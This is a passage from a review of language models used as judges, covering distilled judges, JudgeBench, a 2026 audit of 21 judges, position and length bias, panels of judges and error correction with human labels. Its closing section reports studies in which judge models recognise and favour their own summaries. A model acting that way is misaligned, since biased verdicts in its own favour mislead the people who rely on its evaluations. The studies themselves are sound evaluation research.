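The experiment shows that these test sets don't require the abilities of a large language model. It doesn't prove that a large model uses the same shallow cues as a small one, since two judges can reach the same verdicts in different ways. The failures on LLMBar are better evidence that it does.

Huang and colleagues still see a use for trained judges, as a cheap first stage. They measure how uncertain the judge is from its token probabilities, using the average entropy over the T tokens it writes:

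H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log pₜ(v)

where pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, that step contributes 0.06, and if both have 0.5, it contributes 0.69. They subtract the base model's entropy on the same text, so that the measure reflects what the judge learned from its training, and send the less certain half of the cases to GPT-4. Averaged over four test sets, this raised JudgeLM-7B's accuracy from 69.7% to 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. Sending a random half would have given about 74%.

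### Pairs with a correct answer

Human labels are a weak standard when the question is too hard for the rater. JudgeBench instead uses questions with known answers in college-level knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and Tan and colleagues kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. This produced 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The judge can't rely on differences in style between models, because both answers come from the same model, or on length, because correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561.

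The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. The paper uses 50% as the score for random guessing, but a judge that guessed independently each time, without declaring ties, would be right both times on only 25% of pairs. One that always picked the first answer would score 0%. A guessing judge would reach 50% only if it picked the same answer in both orders.

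| Judge | Correct | Verdict changed with order |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 13.1% | 29.1% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 25.1% | 59.7% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 36.6% | 43.7% |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| Skywork Critic, 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% |
| Skywork Critic, 70B | 57.4% | 18.3% |

JudgeLM-33B's consistency was 91% on its own test set but fell to 62% here. Training on copies with the answers swapped no longer protects the judge from position bias when two answers look alike and differ only in their reasoning.

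Some of the low scores have more mundane causes. PandaLM and JudgeLM accept only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginning of many answers. PandaLM also called a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments. The newer Skywork judges, from September 2024, have a stronger base model, Llama 3.1, and did about as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a detailed judging prompt, but it was at a disadvantage because it had written the answers it was judging.

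Tan and colleagues also had some models solve the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. These similar scores suggest why distilled verdicts are of limited help here. A judge has to work out the answer, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on a hundred thousand verdicts about chat replies won't teach it to do that.

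### Judges that reason first

Reasoning before deciding should help a judge if its main limit is its ability to solve the problem. OpenAI's o3-mini, a general model prompted to judge, scored 70.6% on JudgeBench at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 73.1%. J1, JudgeLRM and RM-R1, all from 2025, use reinforcement learning to train judges to reason before giving a verdict.

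More recently, *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge from the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages. The judge first learned from worked judgments with explicit rubrics. DPO, the preference method also used for Olmo 3, then trained it to prefer verdicts that ignored the answers' order, length and formatting over verdicts swayed by them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the judge when its scores for single answers implied the same winner as its direct comparison.

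The last stage targets a fault found in many judges, whose marks conflict with their own comparisons. FairJudge's marks and comparisons agreed on 65.5% of items, up from 60.6% for its base model, so they still conflict on about a third. As with swap consistency, agreement doesn't show that the verdict is right.

FairJudge agreed with the human labels in PandaLM's test 76.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 74.5% without the reinforcement learning stage, a difference of about 23 questions out of 999, and to 74.1% without the first stage. Reinforcement learning seems to bring a modest gain, but it's hard to say how much of it comes from better reasoning, because the reward was for consistency.

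### What carries over to new data

Comparing a trained judge with older judges can be misleading. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing judges, JudgeLM's developers report a score of 78.5 for their smallest model, but Yang and colleagues report 46.6 for the same model. The two teams evidently ran or scored it differently. A safer comparison is between a judge and its own base model, both tested by the same team on data from outside the judge's training set.

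| Judge | Test | Base model | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 13B | MT-Bench human votes, with ties | 52.3% | 57.7% |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | MT-Bench human votes, no ties | 71.4% | 72.0% |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | FLASK human marks (correlation) | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Skywork Critic, 8B | JudgeBench | 40.9% | 53.4% |
| Skywork Critic, 70B | JudgeBench | 52.3% | 57.4% |
| FairJudge 8B | PandaLM human labels | 69.6% | 76.8% |
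| FairJudge 8B | RewardBench | 82.1% | 84.8% |

Every judge in the table improved on its base model, so Huang and colleagues' results don't mean that training is pointless. But most of the gains are much smaller than on the developers' own tests, and they tend to shrink as the base model gets better. Training helped the 8-billion-weight Skywork model more than twice as much as the 70-billion-weight one. On MT-Bench votes, Prometheus 2 scored seven points higher than its base model in the smaller version and half a point higher in the larger one. The most dependable benefit is a readable verdict in a fixed format, which matters a lot for a weak model. Before training, for example, Vicuna-13B failed to produce a usable pair of scores on 77% of JudgeLM's test questions.

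### GPT-4 as the standard

Much of the evidence for distilled judges measures agreement with GPT-4, which is only loosely related to agreement with people. Suppose GPT-4 picks the same winner as people on 76 of 100 pairs, and a trained judge picks the same winner as GPT-4 on 90. The judge could agree with people on as many as 86 pairs, if it differs from GPT-4 only where GPT-4 is wrong, or as few as 66, if it differs only where GPT-4 is right. Its 90% agreement with GPT-4 therefore doesn't show whether it matches people's choices better or worse than GPT-4 does.

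Strong models also agree with each other more than they agree with people. On FLASK, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, while their correlations with human marks were 0.68 and 0.57 respectively. The two models therefore probably share some tendencies that human raters don't, and a judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts learns those too. Adding a second proprietary model as the standard doesn't solve this problem.

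When GPT-4's judgments are the standard, a trained judge is marked wrong whenever it corrects one of GPT-4's mistakes. This may be why JudgeLM's bias treatments made it more consistent than GPT-4 but lowered its agreement score. If the standard is human votes, like those used to train Vicuna as a judge, a student model can outscore its teacher, but its score depends on what the voters happened to like. JudgeBench's answer keys avoid both problems, but they only work for questions that have a correct answer, and much of what people ask a chat model has none.

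## A 2026 audit of 21 judges

Many projects prompt a general chat model to grade, without special training. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested how well this works. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine companies. Eight of the models have open weights, and the best of these came close to the best proprietary judges on two of three benchmarks, but a judge's rank depended heavily on the benchmark.

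### Three protocols

In the agreement protocol, the judge evaluates each pair of answers once, and the researchers compare its verdict with the benchmark's label. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes; 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is known to be correct; and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, which marks one answer in each pair as better.

The consistency protocol repeats each judgment three to five times and shows every pair of answers in both orders. It covers 17 of the judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. It measures test-retest reliability, the chance-corrected agreement among repeated verdicts, and flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped.

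The bias audit covers all 21 judges on MT-Bench. It shows the judges each pair of answers in both orders and measures whether their verdicts depend on the answers' position or length.

Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order of answers in RewardBench before using it. The benchmark's standard loading script always puts the better answer first, so a judge's agreement with the labels equals the share of times it picks the first answer. Chance agreement is then the same number, so kappa is zero for every judge, regardless of accuracy.

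Every judge got the same prompt and ran at temperature 0. The researchers also tried to suppress the written reasoning that many recent models produce before answering, but they could not suppress it equally in all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a budget of 128 reasoning tokens, and the published settings list no suppression for gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI's open-weight model) or MiniMax M2.7. Those models may have had an advantage.

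### Why kappa is so much lower than agreement

On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human votes 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.376 to 0.511. Each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues call this gap kappa deflation and attribute it to agreement by chance.

Chance explains only about half of it. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa covers all three verdicts. The 2023 results for GPT-4 on the same benchmark show how much this matters, because its agreement with people was 85% without ties and 66% with them. If the three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 33%, and

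κ = (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49

which is about what good judges scored in 2026. Of the 36 points between 85% and 0.49, including the ties accounts for 19 and the correction for chance for 17.

The best judges, with a kappa of 0.49, agree with a human voter about as well as another voter does. Two human raters agreed on 63% of MT-Bench comparisons in the first turn and 67% in the second, which gives kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50 by the same calculation. MT-Bench therefore leaves these judges little room to improve.

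The average gap shrank to about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. The gap equals the judge's error rate when there are two equally common labels, so the gap on RewardBench is small mostly because the judges made few mistakes there.

### Where the open models stand

The table lists the eight open-weight judges and, for comparison, the two proprietary models that ranked in the top four on every benchmark. Ranks among all 21 judges are in brackets.

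| Judge | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench κ | RewardBench κ | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.461 (6) | 0.720 (4) | 0.873 (7) | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| GLM-5 | 0.442 (11) | 0.596 (11) | 0.838 (9) | 0.052 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
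| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 (12) | 0.687 (6) | 0.880 (3) | 0.037 | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) | 0.058 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

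Kimi K2.5, run with reasoning switched off, has the best all-round record of the open judges. The much cheaper gpt-oss-120b is close behind. At the time of the audit, gpt-oss-120b cost $0.15 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Open judges trail most clearly on JudgeBench, where even Kimi scores 0.155 below the leader.

According to the abstract, ranks shift by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but in the full results Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth.

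Some of this movement is noise. All 21 judges fall within 0.135 of one another on MT-Bench, so neighbours in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. If the comparisons are independent, the margin of error on a kappa there is about ±0.03, and Llama, which ranks fifth, could be anywhere from second to fourteenth. On JudgeBench the margin is about ±0.10, but the scores range from 0.271 to 0.875, so Llama would still be sixteenth at best, and noise alone doesn't explain its low rank there.

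This is probably because a judge can predict which chat reply people will like without being able to solve a hard maths problem. GPT-4o, released in 2024 like Llama 3.3, also dropped, from eighth place to eighteenth. Llama 3.3 is still a reasonable choice for grading chat replies, but its MT-Bench result is weak evidence of how well it would grade proofs or code.

The audit's JudgeBench scores are also higher than those from the benchmark's developers. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the audit's single pass, compared with 56.6% under the developers' stricter two-order rule.

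### Position bias in current models

Norman and colleagues define position bias as

bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

over verdicts from both orders. Every answer appears once in each place, so an unbiased judge picks the first place half the time however good the answers are. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest value, 0.002, and Qwen3 8B the highest, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125 despite belonging to the same family as the least biased judge. Its reasoning budget was zero, which may account for part of the difference.

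This measure records only the net direction, so a judge that wrongly favors the first answer on some pairs and the second on equally many others has a bias of zero. MiniMax M2.7 comes close to this. Its bias is only 0.020, but it changes its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers are swapped. This flip rate is a more useful warning than the bias for someone who compares two models on a few dozen questions.

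The published figures are also not quite consistent. A judge that never called ties would have to pick whichever answer came first on at least 38% of pairs to reach a bias of 0.192, yet Qwen3 8B's flip rate on MT-Bench was 18.9%. Different handling of ties could explain this, but the paper doesn't specify how the formula counts them. The bias values are more reliable for ranking judges than for estimating how many verdicts depended on position.

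Position bias also changes with the task. Zarei and colleagues had four judges each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries, with no ties allowed. The verdict followed position on 24% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In the audit, gpt-oss-120b had a flip rate of only 5.2% on MT-Bench. A judge that must choose between two nearly equal summaries may fall back on position.

The direction of the bias can change too. Early judges mostly favoured the first answer, but Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second in a separate test on summaries. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs in that test on which the model's verdict depended on the order of the answers. It chose whichever answer came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no strong preference for either position. In the audit, Claude Haiku 4.5's bias on MT-Bench was a modest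 0.041, so a low figure on chat questions doesn't guarantee a low one on summaries.

Access to a judge's internal activations may let users avoid running every comparison twice. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of those activations. From a single run, the probes predicted which verdicts would change if the order were swapped. They did so for all four judges tested, and better than a baseline that used only outside information such as the verdict itself. A user could then repeat only the doubtful comparisons. In practice, this requires a model with open weights, because the user must be able to read its activations.

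### Repeating a verdict

Qwen3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it also had the strongest position bias and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-strongest bias. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, although Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency-bias paradox. A judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly, and at temperature 0 a model nearly always produces the same output from the same prompt.

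The audit recommends that anyone deploying a judge report kappa alongside raw agreement, test the judge with the answers in both orders, repeat each judgment at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. If a judge's reliability is above 0.95, the audit recommends checking that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

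Repeats are more informative at ordinary temperatures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Temperature 0 reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. The order of the answers was random in each run, so position bias may have caused some of the changes. The test had only 29 questions, each with two good answers, and included no open models.

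Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared repeatability directly with human scores, using two open-weight judges that can run on a personal computer. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each scored 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100, with the same rubric. Nine people scored the same answers.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
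| Correlation with human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human average | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over human average | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Correlation, factual questions | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Correlation, maths | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| Correlation, writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

With a correlation of 0.275, a linear fit to Llama's marks accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the human scores. The more repeatable judge was also less accurate. Tiwari doesn't state the judges' temperature, and such high repeat rates would be expected at a temperature of zero.

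The answers were unusually weak. They came from a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, about a hundredth the size of Vicuna-13B, and half were 77 characters or shorter. Much of the disagreement came from judges rating such answers too generously, so the correlations might be higher for answers from a competent model.

The human raters' scores also had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is unusually high for open-ended writing. The mistakes may have been obvious, which would make the judges' results look worse, or the raters may have shared conventions that the judges' rubric didn't include. The correlations within each category are based on only 60 answers, so they are rough.

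### Longer answers

In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated lists padded with reworded copies of their own items above the originals 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. All three models rated identical answers as ties, so the padding must have caused the higher ratings. The test used only 23 answers, so GPT-4's true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

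Norman and colleagues instead used ordinary MT-Bench answers to measure the correlation between the difference in length between answers and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that verbosity bias has become a much smaller practical concern.

The padding test changes length while holding content fixed, so it measures how extra words affect a verdict. Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so the correlation between length and verdict across them can be near zero even if padding any one answer would improve its verdict.

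The correlation itself may also be unreliable. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer, and X is 100 words longer than Y. When X comes first, the length difference (first answer minus second) is +100 and the first answer wins. When Y comes first, the difference is −100 and the second answer wins. Both verdicts show a preference for length. But if the software keeps the difference at +100 after the swap, one verdict counts as evidence for the bias and the other as evidence against it, so they cancel out.

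*Judging the Judges* (2026) stresses that each verdict must be matched to whichever answer was longer, not to the answer's position in the prompt. Norman and colleagues don't say how they handled this. Their correlations are suspiciously small. Seventeen of the 21 judges are below 0.005, whereas a judge choosing at random on 2,391 pairs in both orders would typically show about 0.01.

*Judging the Judges* also reports results for some of the same models on deliberately lengthened answers. On its scale, where zero means no preference and positive values favour the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter version. The audit's correlations for Llama and Gemini were 0.0011 and 0.0025. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single prompt, and they don't claim that length bias is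 gone, but their advice to stop giving it prominence seems premature. A user of Llama 3.3 should still test it with padded answers.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The audit suppressed reasoning, which probably lowered some scores. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of reasoning in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using three small open-weight Qwen3 models that can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They showed each RewardBench pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

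| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, direct | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, with reasoning | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, direct | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, with reasoning | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, direct | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |
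| Qwen3 4B, direct with rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |

For the 4B model, reasoning raised the average by 10.5 points and took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Putting seven sample judgments in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and took about eight times as much. Reasoning made almost no difference on easy chat questions, where both modes were right on 93% of pairs. On hard questions, only the reasoning mode was right on 22.5% of pairs, and only the direct mode was right on 4.0%. A user could save money by reserving reasoning for difficult cases.

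Reasoning also made the 4B judge more consistent: it kept the same verdict when the answers were swapped on 91.3% of pairs, up from 83.4% without reasoning. When another model had made the wrong answer wordier, consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without, so length still influenced the judge.

The exception was safety, where the 4B model did best with a rubric that spelled out what a proper refusal looks like and when refusing is a mistake. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgments depend on applying a policy, and that a judge can't work out an unstated policy by thinking harder. They say the rubric worked best at every model size, but it lowered the smallest model's safety score from 47.8% to 44.0%. That model scored below chance on hard chat and safety in both modes, and neither remedy made it usable.

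These results come from one model family and one benchmark, and the rubrics were tailored to that benchmark's categories. Larger models may gain less on easy material because they have less room to improve.

### Replacing one judge with another

Projects often switch judges to save money or because a newer version is out. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) is typical. Its researchers picked Qwen3-32B to run locally because its scores had a rank correlation of 0.878 with those of GPT-4.1-mini and 0.881 with those of the larger Llama 3.3 70B. These correlations show that Qwen3-32B ranks answers much as other models do, which is weaker evidence that it judges well than agreement with people would be.

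*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested such replacements on four datasets with human or expert-made labels. It compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion weights, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

For each step, the audit used McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a new judge corrects 60 of the old judge's mistakes in 1,000 items but makes 40 new ones. Its accuracy rises by two points, but 100 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time, so the gain could be luck. Because the audit ran 18 of these tests, it also applied a stricter threshold to avoid mistaking a lucky result for a real improvement.

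Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion weights passed, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is often the more polished one, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. Gains from larger models were smaller and less regular. On PandaLM's test, the 32-billion-weight model scored 76.9%, slightly below the smallest model's 77.9%. No MiniMax release differed from its predecessor by more than 2.2 points on the pairwise datasets.

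Switching between MiniMax releases can still change which of two chatbots is rated higher, because two judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

Better judges were less biased on LLMBar. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts but 14.7% of MiniMax M2.7's. A measure of susceptibility to padding fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, further evidence that length still matters. Yang and colleagues tested these biases on only one dataset. The MiniMax releases also differ from each other in many ways, so the results can't show which changes would make a model a better judge.

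### RAND's stress tests

Users can run many of these checks on their own judge with open-source software from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. The tool, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), has a language model alter a set of graded answers, then checks whether the judge's scores respond as they should. A second model checks the altered answers, and a person can accept, edit or reject them.

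Some alterations should change the score. In the label-flip test, the model rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric but keeps its topic and structure. For judges that give marks on a scale, the tool generates new answers meant to deserve each mark. It can also edit the record of an AI agent's actions to insert or remove a violation.

Other alterations should not change the score. The tool paraphrases the answer, makes it longer or shorter with the same content, or adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. It also submits exact duplicates to check whether the judge gives them the same score. The published tests grade one answer at a time, so they don't test for position bias by swapping the order of two answers.

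Dev and colleagues tried the tool on three proprietary judges and the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. Llama had the highest average on two sets of safety questions, 79% and 74%, and tied with GPT-4o at 91% on agent records. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, Llama scored 53%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama was also by far the cheapest of the four. But the ranking is provisional because most tests used only ten items, so one different verdict moves a score by ten points.

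The audit concludes that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording, but its results on exact duplicates make this less certain. Judges gave the expected mark to between 35% and 53% of the reformatted essays, and to only 38% of the unchanged duplicates, so much of the apparent sensitivity to layout there may be ordinary disagreement about the mark. On FORTRESS, one of the safety sets, judges handled reformatted answers better than paraphrased ones, and on average they caught only half of the answers that the model had rewritten to break the rules.

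## Panels of judges and the problem of self-preference

Every judge makes mistakes, so one remedy is to combine the verdicts of several. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large judge, such as GPT-4, with a panel of small models from different families (sets of related models from the same developer). They hoped that the members' errors would cancel out and that no family could unfairly favour its own models. Later measurements only partly support each of these hopes.

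### A jury of three small models

The panel consisted of two proprietary models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and Command R, an open-weight model from Cohere, where the researchers worked. Each model judged answers independently. For factual questions, each model compared the answer with a reference and marked it correct or incorrect, and the majority verdict was final. For ArenaHard's 500 prompts, the models gave graded scores, which were averaged because three judges often produced no clear majority.

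Verga and colleagues had people check the factual answers too. The table gives each judge's kappa with them.

| Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Command R | Haiku | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.726 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, one search | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.815 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | – | 0.827 | 0.886 | 0.849 | 0.871 |
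| Bamboogle, several searches | – | 0.846 | 0.885 | 0.898 | 0.896 |

The panel beat GPT-4 wherever the researchers tested both, and it cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. But a single member did slightly better than the panel on three of the five sets. The best member changed from set to set, while the panel always came first or second, so a panel is useful when there are no human labels for choosing a single judge.

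GPT-4's poor result also depended on the prompt. When the researchers told it not to overthink the task, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the panel's to 0.699, so GPT-4 scored higher than both.

The panel reduced favouritism. On ArenaHard, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters had ranked it fourth. On Bamboogle, each judge model received its highest score from itself. The panel's scores differed from human scores with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. In a majority vote, one biased member can change the result only when the other two disagree.

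### When voting helps

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, voting leaves accuracy at 80%. Real panels fall in between. For example, if the judges share one verdict on 39% of items and decide independently on the rest, the majority is right 0.39 · 80% + 0.61 · 89.6% = 85.9% of the time.

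The 39% matches a measured correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In two of them, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer served as the standard. On the main dataset, the average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of effective votes for k judges:

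k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.18

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single judge, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items of the main dataset, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Judges that assess safety can also agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

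Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, apart from one method that was too unstable to rely on.

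These results damage the jury study less than they seem to. Kohli identified the best judge using the correct answers, which a user normally lacks. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the main dataset, so the panel still beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average. Many items are ambiguous, and some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

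Voting also doesn't remove a bias that most members share. *Judging the Judges* compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. In a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges, from three companies, chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A panel of those four would usually favour the markdown version too.

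Researchers still use panels. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, compared summaries of customer reviews using five judges from five families, including the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2, and required three votes out of five. They report that the judges largely agreed on which summaries were better. This agreement is encouraging, but it could also come from a shared bias.

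### Correcting judges with human labels

A majority vote can catch fewer bad answers than each judge does alone. If three independent judges each catch 25% of bad answers, the majority catches 0.25³ + 3 · 0.25² · 0.75, or 15.6%.

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore, fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts checked the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of comments were invalid, so a judge could approve nearly everything and still look accurate.

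A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. A "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four judges object, caught 30.9%. About 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule can catch them.

The researchers' main goal, though, was to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and this doesn't require a correct verdict on every comment. Let g be the true share of valid comments, a the share of valid comments a judge accepts, and b the share of invalid ones it wrongly accepts. The judge then approves a share

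P = g · a + (1 − g) · b

of all comments. Suppose human labels show that a is 0.96 and b is 0.75. If the judge approves 93.9% of a new model's comments, then g = (0.939 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or 90%. The division by 0.21 makes this estimate fragile, because an error of one point in P shifts g by almost five. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted the equation to all the judges and models at once, in a regression anchored by the human labels.

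| Method | Largest error in estimated share of valid feedback, in points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing labels | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression without human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with labels for five models | 1.2 |

Labels for a single model were enough for the regression to match the best voting rule. The comparison between 1.2 and 2.8 is a little unfair, however, because the veto's figure is its worst error over six models, while the regression's is an average over six trials, each with one model held out. Labelling the feedback of five models also took about 200 hours of work, though the veto needed human labels too, to show that four was the right threshold.

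The regression does not identify which comments are wrong. It also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model, which is false if the judge favours its own answers. Researchers who use chat models to label social science data similarly correct their estimates with human labels.

### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) summarise 2,000 news articles, then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In one test the model was asked to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

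GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. After training on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognised their own summaries with more than 90% accuracy. Across the trained versions, a model's preference for its own summaries rose almost linearly with its ability to recognise them. In one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name, so swapping the labels reversed their preferences.

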